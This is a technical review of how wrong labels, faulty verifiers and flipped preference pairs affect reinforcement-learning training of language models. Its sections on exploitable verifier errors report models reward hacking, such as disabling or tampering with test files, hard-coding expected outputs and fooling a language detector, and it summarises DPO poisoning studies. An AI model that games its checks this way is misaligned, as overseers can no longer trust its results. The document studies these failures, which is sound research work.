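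Plesner and colleagues found that flipping rewards for individual rollouts did more harm than flipping them for whole questions. Qwen3 8B peaked at 90.0 per cent with clean rewards. At a noise rate of 10 per cent, it peaked at 89.1 per cent with whole-question flips and 86.4 per cent with individual flips. GLM4 9B showed the same pattern. Lv and colleagues had expected the opposite, and flipped whole questions because they thought individual flips would merely slow training. Plesner and colleagues' runs with individual flips used only one or two seeds, but the direction of the difference makes sense.

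In GRPO, a group of eight correct rollouts has no effect on the weights, because the rewards are all equal. A wrong reference answer flips all eight rewards, so they stay equal and still have no effect. But if each reward has an independent 10 per cent chance of being flipped, 57 per cent of such groups will contain at least one flip, and GRPO will then penalise a correct rollout with an advantage as low as −2.65. These penalties fall at random, so they don't teach a consistent error, but they add noise to training just as the policy is becoming reliable.

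Random flips sometimes do substantial harm. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments in which flipping individual rewards lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending mainly on the model. Those runs had a KL penalty and no clipping, and a short test suggested that restoring clipping would recover about six points. Gupta and Joshi also note that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in Lv and colleagues' experiment when only 30 per cent of questions were flipped. $J$ was then 0.4, so the theory predicted slower learning rather than a collapse.

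### When coin tosses raise scores

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. A coin toss has a $J$ of zero, so the theory predicts no systematic improvement. Lv and colleagues' model learned nothing at the same $J$, but they used a different model and algorithm, and tossed the coin once per question.

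Researchers have proposed three main explanations. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping. If a token has a probability of 10 per cent when the policy writes a rollout, clipping stops training from raising it much above 12 per cent on that batch. A token that starts at 85 per cent can never reach its limit, which is 1.2 times 85, or 102 per cent. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but clipping cuts short some of the upward pushes on rare tokens and none of those on very common ones. On balance, this makes the policy's most common behaviour even more common.

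One such habit of Qwen2.5-Math-7B is writing a program as part of its reasoning, although it can't run the program. The share of responses that did this rose from 65 per cent to more than 90 per cent, and Shao and colleagues think the habit helps the model with maths. Random rewards often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2, which fits Shao and colleagues' account if those models have no equally useful habit to amplify. The account requires several updates per batch, because clipping has no effect on the first update.

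*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes Qwen's gains from random rewards to contamination, since the model had probably seen the test problems in training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6 per cent of MATH-500 problems from their openings, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards produced stable gains. The paper also found that Qwen's base models do much worse when the prompt uses the official chat template, so their scores before training probably understate what they can do. The instruction-tuned version, which was trained on that format, gained very little from random rewards.

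*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both accounts. It argues that the clipping effect is too small to act as a learning signal and mainly makes the policy's output less varied. It also reports gains in models outside the Qwen family and attributes them to the strength of the starting model. On contamination, it points out that its training set is not among the listed sources of Qwen2.5-Math's data. This only partly answers the charge, which concerns memorised test questions, because training on new problems could still make it easier for the model to use what it memorised.

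*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the questions in its training prompts with strings of random tokens and assigned rewards by coin toss. One version of the prompts began with an instruction to solve the maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a final line, while the other contained only the tokens. The two versions led to sharply different results in OLMo 2, and the same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Two checkpoints of OLMo 2 also responded differently to identical rollouts and rewards. So the effect of random rewards depends on the behaviour the prompt elicits and on what the model could already do, and it doesn't require a real question or a label.

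These explanations can all be partly true. Contamination explains why the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a competition held after Qwen2.5-Math's release, but it can't easily explain a response to random tokens. The dispute is still open. A large rise in a model's MATH-500 score after training on bad labels doesn't show that the model coped with them, since the score might have risen about as much with no labels.

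### Labels taken from the model's own mistakes

Shao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on wrong answers it had given, and its MATH-500 accuracy came within five points of what it reached when trained on correct answers. Zhu and Kang suspected the dataset, so they checked 20 of the supposedly wrong answers and found that 8 were right.

They then rechecked the full dataset with GPT-5 Pro and removed the 16.4 per cent of labels that were right. GPT-5 Pro listed every valid answer to each problem, and they dropped any label that matched one, so an incorrect answer in the list would only have made them discard a usable wrong label. They checked a final random sample of 100 decisions by hand and found no errors, which puts the error rate below about 3 per cent.

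Training on the remaining labels instead of correct ones lowered the model's score by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 points on AIME and 8.5 points on AMC, another competition. The model did no better than one rewarded only for putting an answer in a box, so the wrong labels had removed all of the improvement that depended on correctness.

The average drop in benchmark score grew steadily from 1.5 points with 10 per cent wrong labels to 9.8 points with 100 per cent. Zhu and Kang conclude that no noise rate is safe. The trend is convincing, but the 1.5-point drop is too small to be convincing on its own. AIME 2024 and 2025 have 60 problems in total, so one problem is worth 1.7 points, and the paper reports the AIME drop at 100 per cent noise as 10.0 points in the main text but 11.4 in the appendix.

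Wrong labels also shortened the model's responses. On AIME, the average length fell from 1,343 tokens with clean labels to 932 with wrong ones, and making just 10 per cent of the labels wrong shortened it by 76 tokens. Training on wrong labels slightly improved the model's first answer but narrowed its range of answers. When it had several attempts at each problem, it solved up to 6.1 per cent fewer than before training.

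This probably happened because the wrong labels were easy for the model to match. Its average reward was about two and a half times as high as with correct labels. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation-bias loop, in which training rewards the model for mistakes it already tends to make. But their dataset exaggerates the effect because it contains only problems the model had got wrong, each labelled with the model's own answer. In an ordinary dataset, many wrong labels would fall on problems the model usually gets right, and would be harder to match.

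#### Random numbers as labels

Zhu and Kang also used random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as labels. The model finished 6.7 to 27.8 points below its untrained scores, even though the researchers stopped after two passes because it was collapsing. This drop is surprising because few rollouts should match such a label, so the algebra suggests that most of the labels would do nothing.

AdamW may be responsible. If almost no group in a batch has a match, a few accidental matches supply nearly all of the gradient, and AdamW scales it up to a step of roughly normal size. The policy then moves in arbitrary directions, and these runs had no KL penalty to limit how far it went. A single wrong label that shares its batches with correct ones wouldn't cause this.

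Wang and colleagues got a milder result with random errors. They altered 60 or 90 per cent of the answers in their 1,209-problem dataset by adding or subtracting a number up to 10 and sometimes changing the sign. The average score on six benchmarks was 35.9 per cent with clean labels, 34.6 per cent with 60 per cent of labels wrong and 31.2 per cent with 90 per cent wrong. PPO gave similar figures. With 90 per cent wrong, about 120 correct labels remained, yet the model scored below the 35.0 per cent it reached when trained on the wind problem alone. One correct label had been enough for that score, so the roughly 1,100 wrong ones must have done some harm. As in their test of four labels on one problem, these scores come from each run's best checkpoint.

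#### Differences between models

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) used labels much like Zhu and Kang's. They took 2,048 problems that a model could solve only sometimes and, for some of them, replaced the reference answer with the model's most common wrong answer. Each label was used to grade about 124 rollouts over the run.

With up to 30 per cent of labels wrong, most models performed about as well as with clean labels. Qwen models kept improving on maths and science with as many as 70 per cent wrong. Llama models got worse on both subjects when 50 per cent or more of the labels were wrong, and so did Qwen models on graph puzzles, which are rare in their original training data. Familiarity with the subject therefore seems to matter more than the model family.

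Llama's training rewards rose almost equally fast at every noise rate, so it was learning the wrong answers about as easily as the right ones. Rahman and colleagues link this to what they call unfaithful reasoning, where the working doesn't support the final answer. A model that can attach any answer to any working can match a wrong label without changing how it reasons, but it also learns little from a correct label.

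To test how earlier training affects a model's tolerance of wrong labels, researchers trained a small Llama model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then on worked solutions with explicit reasoning. The model then improved during reinforcement learning even with 70 per cent of labels wrong. A version trained on the same mathematical text but only on final solutions improved less. This comparison is better evidence than one between Qwen and Llama, which differ in many ways.

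#### Human errors in BIRD

These researchers all made their own wrong labels, but BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, already contained some. Zhu and Kang took 600 of its training examples and corrected 372 of them, or 62 per cent, with a second person checking each correction. They trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original and corrected versions. The models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher when trained on the corrected version, on a test set that had also been corrected.

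This experiment is the most realistic and one of the clearest. It also shows that wrong labels can affect large models. But the dataset was small and most of its labels were wrong, which is very different from having one wrong label among thousands.

### Why the conclusions differ

Gupta and Joshi attribute the difference between the "good enough" and "destructive" results to the type of noise. Lv and Plesner and their colleagues used random flips, whereas Zhu and Kang used wrong answers that the model already favoured. If flips are redrawn each time at a rate of 40 per cent, $J$ is 0.2 for every prompt, so training on every prompt still favours the right answer on average. If 40 per cent of the stored labels are wrong, $J$ is 1 for most prompts and zero or negative for the rest, and the policy can learn those wrong answers one by one. The model's own mistakes may also share causes, such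 as stopping a calculation too early, so that many wrong labels reinforce the same habit.

The distinction is valid, but it explains less of the disagreement than it seems to. At noise rates of around 50%, the reported losses are similar.

| Experiment | Wrong labels or rewards | Noise rate | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues, MATH-500 | Random flips of whole questions | 40% | 3.8 |
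| Plesner and colleagues, Python problems solved | Random flips, redrawn at each visit | 40% | 5.8 |
| Wang and colleagues, MATH-500 | Answers altered at random | 60% | 1.8 |
| Zhu and Kang, MATH-500 | Model's own mistakes | 50% | over 3 |

The models, training lengths and numbers of runs differ, so the order of the rows means little. But a reader couldn't tell from the last column which paper calls noise destructive. Rahman and colleagues' results are consistent with this, because they used the model's own mistakes and still describe training as robust at moderate noise rates.

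Much of the disagreement is about what to compare the loss with. Lv and colleagues compare it with the whole improvement from training, most of which came from format and style, so a loss of three or four points is minor. Zhu and Kang compare it with the smaller part of the improvement that depends on correct answers, and the same loss is a large share of that part. Zhu and Kang's comparison is the better measure of what labels contribute, though a developer who only wants a higher score may reasonably care more about the whole improvement.

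The effect of noise type is clearest within single studies, where the model and training stay the same. Yang and colleagues found that wrong labels the policy could match did more harm than those it couldn't, and Plesner and colleagues found that individual flips did more harm than whole-group flips. Errors that the policy can learn to trigger on any prompt are a separate danger because they can spread far beyond the prompts where they began.

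### From thousands of wrong labels to one

Zhu and Kang's figures allow a rough estimate of the effect of a single wrong label. At a noise rate of 10 per cent, about 1,280 wrong labels lowered average accuracy by 1.5 points, and at 100 per cent, 12,769 lowered it by 9.8 points. If every wrong label contributed equally, each would lower average accuracy by about a thousandth of a point. One question on MATH-500 is worth 0.2 points, so the expected effect of one wrong label would be about a two-hundredth of a question.

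The same calculation for the BIRD experiment gives 0.015 to 0.03 points per label. A larger effect makes sense because the experiment had only 600 labels and used each one to grade more than three times as many rollouts, but the effect is still far too small to detect.

The damage from wrong labels probably doesn't add up evenly. If wrong labels harm a model by reinforcing the same habits, a single one does less than an equal share of the damage. A wrong label could do more on a prompt where the policy is about equally likely to give the right and wrong answers, since GRPO changes such a policy fastest.

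The estimate also covers only average accuracy on questions outside the training set, so it could miss a single label's effect if that effect is concentrated elsewhere. One wrong answer to a training question about a drug's dose might change what the model advises about that drug without changing its average score on a medical test. Correct labels for other prompts would do little to counteract this if few of them concerned the same drug. None of these experiments measured the trained model's answers to the mislabelled prompts or the prompts most similar to them, where the effect of one wrong label among thousands would be most likely to show.

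## Errors the model can learn to exploit

A verifier that wrongly rewards one response in a hundred may do little harm or ruin the model, depending largely on what the wrongly rewarded responses have in common. If they share a property that the policy can reproduce on any prompt, such as a particular word, the policy can earn the undeserved reward on every prompt. It then produces the property more and more often, and an initially low false-positive rate can climb to nearly 100 per cent. The policy can match an isolated wrong reference answer only when that one problem comes up.

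### Rewarding a word

Egashira and colleagues tested this by adding errors to a perfect verifier. They trained two models on sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can always work out the right answer, so the researchers could track true accuracy alongside the faulty rewards. The table gives accuracy, in per cent, on 500 new problems after training.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
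|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Random: half of wrong answers rewarded | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Random: half of correct answers rejected | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Answers within 10 per cent of the right one rewarded | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Any response with a certain opening word rewarded | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Any response with a certain programming word rewarded | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Untrained model | 20.6 | 16.2 |

The random errors did limited damage, as the theory of $J$ predicts. Rewarding the agreeable opening word made both models stop improving well short of what they could have reached. Rewarding the programming word left them far worse than before training. The pattern was the same with three random seeds and with a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo.

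Each run used every problem once, with four rollouts per problem and 128,000 rollouts in all. A single wrong reference answer would have been used to grade only four rollouts, while a word that triggered a reward could do so in any of the 128,000.

The error rate before training was a poor predictor of the outcome. In one test, the researchers changed the verifier that accepted approximate answers so that it accepted them only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. It made fewer mistakes at the outset but led to worse results, probably because all its mistakes pushed the policy in the same direction. Another verifier rejected every answer written in English, so its false-negative rate began close to 100 per cent, yet it only delayed learning. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo found a way to confuse the language detector.

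A false positive is also harmless if the policy never triggers it. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote the programming word during training, so the verifier that had ruined the other two models did not harm it. Some properties are also hard for a model to control. When the verifier rewarded wrong answers of a particular length, the false-positive rate mostly stayed below 30 per cent and learning was only slower.

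### Frequency and conditional advantage

The policy learned the behaviour that normally goes with the rewarded word or phrase (the trigger), rather than just inserting the trigger into otherwise unchanged answers. That behaviour could help or hurt. Egashira and colleagues measure this effect with the conditional advantage, which is the average advantage of responses containing the trigger, calculated from the true rewards.

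Suppose the policy writes 100 rollouts, of which 20 are correct. Treating them as one group, each correct rollout has a true advantage of +2 and each wrong one −0.5. Trigger A appears in ten rollouts, three of them correct. Trigger B appears in ten others, only one of them correct. Their conditional advantages are

$$C_A = \frac{3 \times 2 - 7 \times 0.5}{10} = +0.25 \qquad C_B = \frac{1 \times 2 - 9 \times 0.5}{10} = -0.25$$

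Multiplying by the frequency of 0.1 gives +0.025 for A and −0.025 for B. These are the average pushes that a perfect verifier would give the two triggers, so it would make A slightly more common and B slightly less common.

Suppose a faulty verifier rewards every response that contains trigger A, or every response that contains trigger B. In both cases, the ten rollouts with the trigger each get a reward and an advantage of about +1.6, and the average push is about +0.16. Training therefore promotes the two triggers almost equally, but with different effects on accuracy. If A's behaviour spreads to every response and keeps its current accuracy, accuracy rises from 20 to 30 per cent, then stalls because every response gets the same reward. If B's behaviour spreads in the same way, accuracy falls to 10 per cent.

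To test the idea, the researchers trained OLMo3-7B about 60 times, each with a different three-token phrase as the trigger. All the phrases already appeared in 5 to 15 per cent of the model's responses. The researchers describe four of these runs in detail.

| Content of the phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Product | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the prompt's instructions | 12.8% | −0.13 | −0.017 | 2% |
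| Announces a check of the answer | 5.9% | −0.14 | −0.008 | 89% |
| Begins the first addition | 5.1% | +0.21 | +0.011 | 72% |
| Adds a number to a running result | 12.1% | +0.27 | +0.033 | 68% |

The four examples don't support Gupta and Joshi's summary of the study, which says that the drop in accuracy follows the product of frequency and conditional advantage. The phrase that did least harm has a negative product, and a product only twice as large went with a total collapse. Egashira and colleagues themselves name the two factors but don't multiply them. In their account, a common trigger causes a collapse if its conditional advantage is negative and a plateau if it is positive. A rare trigger tends to die out if its conditional advantage is negative, but can spread if it is positive because the policy learns it along with correct answers.

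The collapsed model learned to repeat the instructions over and over instead of solving the problem. The model rewarded for announcing a check stopped using the phrase and learned to do the sums.

### Why a trigger catches on or dies out

A similar threshold appears in the theory of Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. They assume a verifier that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones, and they ignore the randomness of sampling. Let $q$ be the share of accepted responses that are wrong. Let $\bar s_H$, $\bar s_G$ and $\bar s_N$ be the average directions in which moving the weights makes wrongly accepted, correct and rejected responses more likely. They prove that $q$ grows whenever

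$$(\bar s_H - \bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G - \bar s_N) + q\,\lVert \bar s_H - \bar s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

The first term is negative if learning to give correct answers also moves the policy away from the wrongly accepted ones. The second is never negative and grows with $q$. Suppose the first term is −0.2 and the squared distance in the second is 1. If 10 per cent of accepted responses are wrong, the sum is −0.1 and their share shrinks. If 30 per cent are wrong, the sum is +0.1 and their share grows, which increases the second term and speeds up the growth.

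This would explain why one phrase with a negative conditional advantage started at a frequency of 5.9 per cent and disappeared, while another started at 12.8 per cent and became dominant. But two phrases are weak evidence for a threshold, and the directions change as the model learns, so a phrase that starts to become more common may not continue to do so.

Egashira and colleagues also found that an unreliable reward is harder to exploit. When the verifier rewarded the programming word only 80 per cent of the time, neither model collapsed completely, though Qwen began to before recovering after about 100 steps. At 50 per cent, the policy didn't exploit the word, and training went almost as well as with a perfect verifier.

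Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a conditional advantage that was too low, but the conditional advantage depends only on true rewards, so it doesn't change when the verifier rewards wrong answers less often. A likelier reason is that responses without the trigger came to earn more. If the verifier rewards trigger B's wrong answers half the time, responses with the trigger earn a reward about 55 per cent of the time. At first that is more than the 21 per cent for other responses, so training still favours the trigger, though less than half as strongly as before. But the researchers chose problems on which clean training raises accuracy to about 90 per cent, and once the policy is right more than 55 per cent of the time without the trigger, using it lowers the reward. If the verifier rewards the wrong answers 80 per cent of the time, responses with the trigger earn a reward about 82 per cent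 of the time, and the policy gains much less by answering correctly without it.

### False positives without a common trigger

Many real false positives contain nothing the policy can reuse. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined 2,821 cases in which a program earned a reward from one set of tests but failed a more thorough set. An audit found that about 48 per cent of the programs were definitely wrong. The others included adequate programs that a faulty extra test had rejected.

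The cases clustered by task, and the paper concludes that the policy collected these rewards by "selection rather than learning". According to Gupta and Joshi, the false positives did not increase over 800 steps, and the leaky tests inflated the training reward without changing accuracy on other problems. This makes sense if each set of tests had its own gap. A program that mishandles empty lists may pass tests that don't include one, but the same mistake earns nothing on a task whose tests do. An isolated wrong reference answer is more like one of these gaps than like a rewarded word.

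### Small beginnings

An exploit can start from very few examples if the verifier keeps rewarding it. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic game that involved combining given numbers to reach a target. The model returned both its solution and the file that tested it, so it could pass by tampering with the test or the problem. Earning a reward this way, without doing the intended task, is called reward hacking.

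When the researchers trained eight models directly with reinforcement learning, two learned to tamper. They then fine-tuned the other six on 15,599 worked answers from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, before reinforcement learning. All the answers had passed the test, but about 190 of them (1.2 per cent) had done so by tampering. During reinforcement learning, two of the six models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, tampered heavily, reaching peaks of 80 to 90 per cent of cases. The other four tampered in fewer than 20 per cent of cases or hardly at all.

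The bad examples caused the hacking, at least in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the researchers removed them and repeated the training, the model's hacking rate stayed near zero. The model had also picked up a particular method, nearly always disabling the test, as o4-mini had sometimes done. A smaller model that had learned to tamper without any examples changed the target number instead.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also cheated more on HumanEval, a programming benchmark. Among its solutions that passed the visible tests, the share an AI monitor flagged as cheating rose from 3 to 38 per cent. The flagged solutions typically hard-coded the expected outputs, a different form of cheating from disabling a test.

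The 190 examples shared a theme, the models saw each of them five times, and reinforcement learning then rewarded tampering on every problem. Before reinforcement learning, the hacking rate was still close to zero. The 1.2 per cent figure is therefore not evidence that a single bad example is dangerous.

Correct examples also seemed to dilute the bad ones. Llama-3.2-3B hacked in fewer than 20 per cent of cases after training on about 190 bad examples among 15,599, but in about 80 per cent after training on 100 among 2,000. The amount of fine-tuning differed too, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the share of bad examples matters more than their number.

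A policy is more likely to learn an exploit when it can't do the task honestly. If every honest attempt in a group fails, GRPO gives a large advantage to a single response that uses the exploit. *Kevin* (2025), a paper on training models to write fast code for graphics chips, reports that a small model often copied the reference program it was meant to replace. Switching to a more capable model reduced the problem but didn't end it.

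#### Chance discovery

The random seed can determine whether the policy finds an exploit. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) trained a model with half a billion parameters against the same AI judge with ten different seeds. Five of the ten runs collapsed on one maths dataset, and three of ten on another. They set a low threshold for collapse, counting any run in which the judge wrongly accepted at least 200 of 8,000 responses. But the number of false positives varied widely across runs on the first dataset, with a mean of 655 and a standard deviation of 1,286.

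Chance matters less when an error is easy to find. With a different verifier, all five of Li and colleagues' runs collapsed. Egashira and colleagues' repeated runs also had consistent outcomes, perhaps because the triggers were common enough to appear early in every run.

Because chance plays a role, a single wrong reward among thousands could change a whole model. The reward might reinforce a rare trick just enough for the policy to try it again. If the verifier also rewarded the trick on other prompts, those later rewards could make it common. This is conjecture, and the first wrong reward would matter only because the verifier made the same mistake elsewhere.

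### Testing a suspect label

When a label looks wrong, it is useful to check whether the behaviour it rewards would also earn a reward on other prompts. Suppose the reference answer for the sum of the numbers from 1 to 20 is 190, which rewards a policy for stopping one number early. If an annotator made this mistake once, the correct labels on similar sums will penalise stopping early. If a faulty script produced the reference answers for all the sums, stopping early will earn a reward on every one of them. The label on the first problem is the same in both cases, but only the faulty script teaches the policy a habit that keeps earning rewards.

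A human annotator who picks the stereotyped answer to one question makes an isolated error, provided the other labels reward looking for evidence. But if many annotators share the stereotype, the policy can earn rewards by applying it throughout the dataset.

Developers can't run this test on the training rewards alone. Moya and colleagues prove that if a verifier is the only source of information about correctness, the training record looks the same whether all the answers it accepts are correct or some are wrong. Developers therefore have to check a sample of the rewarded responses by other means and look for features that the wrong ones share. How often the policy already produces those features gives a rough idea of how soon it could start exploiting them.

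## Flipped preference pairs

A wrong label on a preference pair marks the worse response as preferred, so training pushes the model towards that response and away from the better one. The push is stronger when the model already scores the better response further above the worse one, and the same formula gives its strength for reward models and for DPO.

### How hard one pair pulls

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method of ranking competitors from paired comparisons. Let $r_w$ be the score of the response that the label calls better, and $r_l$ the score of the other. The margin is $m = r_w - r_l$, and the model takes the probability of the label to be $1/(1+e^{-m})$. Training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability:

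$$L = -\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}} = \log(1+e^{-m})$$

The weight of a pair is the rate at which its loss falls as the margin grows:

$$-\frac{dL}{dm} = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

A label's weight equals the probability that the reward model gives to the opposite label, so labels that the model rates as less probable have more weight.

Suppose the true margin between two responses is 3 and the reward model has learned it. A correctly labelled pair has a weight of $1/(1+e^{3})$, or 0.047. Flipping the label changes the margin to −3 and raises the weight to 0.953. One flipped pair therefore contributes a gradient as large as that of $e^3$, or about 20, correctly labelled copies.

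DPO uses the same loss with a different margin. Instead of scores from a reward model, it compares how much more likely each response has become than it was under a frozen copy of the policy:

$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]$$

In this formula $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the responses labelled better and worse, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the frozen copy, and $\beta$ is a constant that controls how far the policy can drift from it. A training step on the pair moves the weights in the direction

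$$\beta\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}\cdot\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big)$$

A flip swaps the two gradients, which reverses the direction, and it also changes the weight. (In GRPO, reversing the marks leaves the size of the update as it was.)

The ratio of 20 to 1 applies only after the model has learned the margin. When DPO begins, the policy and its frozen copy are identical, so every margin is zero and every pair, flipped or correct, has a weight of a half. As the policy learns from the correct pairs, their weight shrinks and the weight of the flipped pairs grows. The correctly labelled examples in Ren's small network lost weight in the same way.

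A DPO margin of 3 is also large. The gap in log-probability between the two responses has to change by 30 to reach it when $\beta$ is 0.1, and by 300 when $\beta$ is 0.01. In a short run, many weights probably stay much closer to 0.5.

### Many copies and a single pair

If a dataset contains many copies of the same pair and a share $\varepsilon$ of them are flipped, the margin stops moving when the two sides pull equally hard:

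$$\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1+e^{m}} = \frac{\varepsilon}{1+e^{-m}} \qquad\text{so}\qquad m = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

The margin settles at 4.6 when 1 per cent of the copies are flipped, at 2.2 with 10 per cent, at 0.85 with 30 per cent, and at zero with 50 per cent. Flips therefore lower the model's confidence about which response is better, but don't reverse its preference until they are the majority. The margin doesn't grow for ever because each flip carries a heavy weight.

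The margin settles at 3 when 4.7 per cent of the copies are flipped, which is one flip for every 20 correct labels. This is because, under the Bradley–Terry model, a true margin of 3 means that judges choose the worse response 4.7 per cent of the time.

A flipped pair that occurs only once has no correct copies to counteract it. Its loss keeps falling as its margin grows, so no finite margin minimises the loss. Training reverses the model's preference faster than it then strengthens the reversed preference. If the margin starts at −3 and moves at a speed proportional to the pair's weight, it reaches zero in less than a fifth of the time it then needs to reach +3.

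In practice, other pairs do counteract a unique flip, because they train the same weights. If a flipped label marks a rude reply as better than a polite one, thousands of other pairs may still favour politeness. The run also has to last long enough for the flip to take effect. Preference training often passes through the data only once or twice, so each pair contributes to one or two steps, whereas the wind problem's label affected every step of its run.

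Even when all the labels are right, a few extra copies of one preference pair can cause errors that look like the effect of a wrong label. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) describes a small example with three responses and a policy too simple to fit every comparison at once. DPO raised the average reward when the dataset contained equal numbers of each comparison, but when the numbers were unequal, it ranked the responses in the wrong order and lowered the reward.

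### Two routes to the policy

If developers train a reward model first, a flipped pair affects the policy only by changing the reward model's scores, and reinforcement learning then magnifies the change. In idealised training with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, raising one response's score by $\Delta$ relative to another's multiplies the odds of the first over the second by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a scoring error of 0.5 in favour of the worse response multiplies its odds over the better one by about 150.

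The policy also writes responses that no annotator saw, so a flip's effect on the reward model's scoring in general matters more than its effect on the score for the original pair. If the flipped pair happened to reward a long, rambling answer, the reward model could start to score long answers slightly higher, and the policy could then get a higher reward on any prompt by writing more. A single flip among thousands of pairs should hardly change how the reward model scores length, but many annotators who prefer long answers would give it a bias that the policy could exploit.

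Reward models seem to average out scattered errors fairly well. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports training an 8-billion-parameter reward model for five passes on labels with 25 per cent random corruption. The model scored 0.804 on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better response, close to its score with clean labels. When all the labels were corrupted, it scored 0.532, near chance. Flipping every label would have reversed the model's preferences, so the corrupted labels must have been replaced at random. Some would have been right by luck, which means that fewer than 25 per cent of the labels were wrong in the first test. A reward model with a good benchmark score could also still have an odd preference that a policy would learn to exploit when optimised against it.

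DPO has no such intermediate step, so the error in a flipped pair becomes "a direct gradient on the policy" (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026, *PLC-DPO*). The gradient acts on the exact words of the two stored responses, even if the policy would never have written them. Every flipped pair therefore affects training from the first time it appears, whereas a wrong reference answer in RLVR has no effect until a rollout matches it.

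*Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) says DPO is widely acknowledged to be more sensitive to data quality than PPO, the usual algorithm for training against a reward model. It attributes this mainly to the reward model, which generalises from many pairs before the policy learns anything. The paper also presents a theorem that a small perturbation of the preferences affects DPO more than PPO.

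Studies of deliberate corruption point in the same direction, though the comparison is loose. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, AAAI 2025) found that corrupting well under 1 per cent of the pairs could make a DPO-trained model behave harmfully, although even half a per cent of that dataset was more than 200 pairs. The paper compares this with about 4 per cent for PPO, a figure from another team's earlier work. The low figure for DPO required altered prompts as well as flipped labels, in pairs selected for their effect. When the researchers changed only the labels, they needed about a quarter of the data even with selected pairs, and about half to get the same effect with random ones. Honest mistakes are much more like the random flips than the selected ones.

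### When a correct label backfires

Training on a correctly labelled pair can still make the preferred response less likely. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities, so it can fall while both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected one's log-probability falls faster. The lost probability goes to other responses. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement.

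The researchers used a simple setup in which each prompt contained a statement and the model replied in one token whether it agreed. After a short round of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, they ran DPO on a single random prompt, and repeated this ten times for each model and pair of answers. The table gives the largest drop during training, averaged over the ten runs.

| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred answer | Answers of different meaning that gained |
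|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | – |

In the last row, the probability went to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes". In the other rows, some of it went to answers with a different or opposite meaning, although nothing in the data had favoured them.

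The cause lies in the model's final layer, which scores each token by the inner product of the text's feature vector with a vector belonging to that token. DPO moves the feature vector towards the preferred token's vector and away from the rejected one's. Suppose the vectors are (2, 0) for "No", (3, 1) for "Never" and (−2, 0) for "Yes". Preferring "No" to "Never" moves the feature vector in the direction

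$$(2, 0) - (3, 1) = (-1, -1)$$

and the scores change in proportion to

$$\text{No: } -2 \qquad \text{Never: } -4 \qquad \text{Yes: } +2$$

"No" has gained on "Never", as the label demands, but "Yes" has gained on both. The two negative answers have so much in common that subtracting one from the other leaves hardly any negativity, and what remains points towards agreement. (The example leaves out the changes that training makes to the token vectors themselves.)

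Flipping the label would reverse all three signs. "Never" would gain the most, "No" would also gain, and "Yes" would lose, so the wrong label would work better for anyone who wanted the model to disagree. Razin and colleagues didn't test this, but it follows from the same algebra.

For longer responses, the loss of probability also depends on how similar the model's internal representations of the two texts are. Razin and colleagues derived a score for this similarity and used it to select sets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset. The more similar the two responses within a set's pairs were by this score, the more probability the preferred responses lost. The number of characters the two texts shared did not predict the loss.

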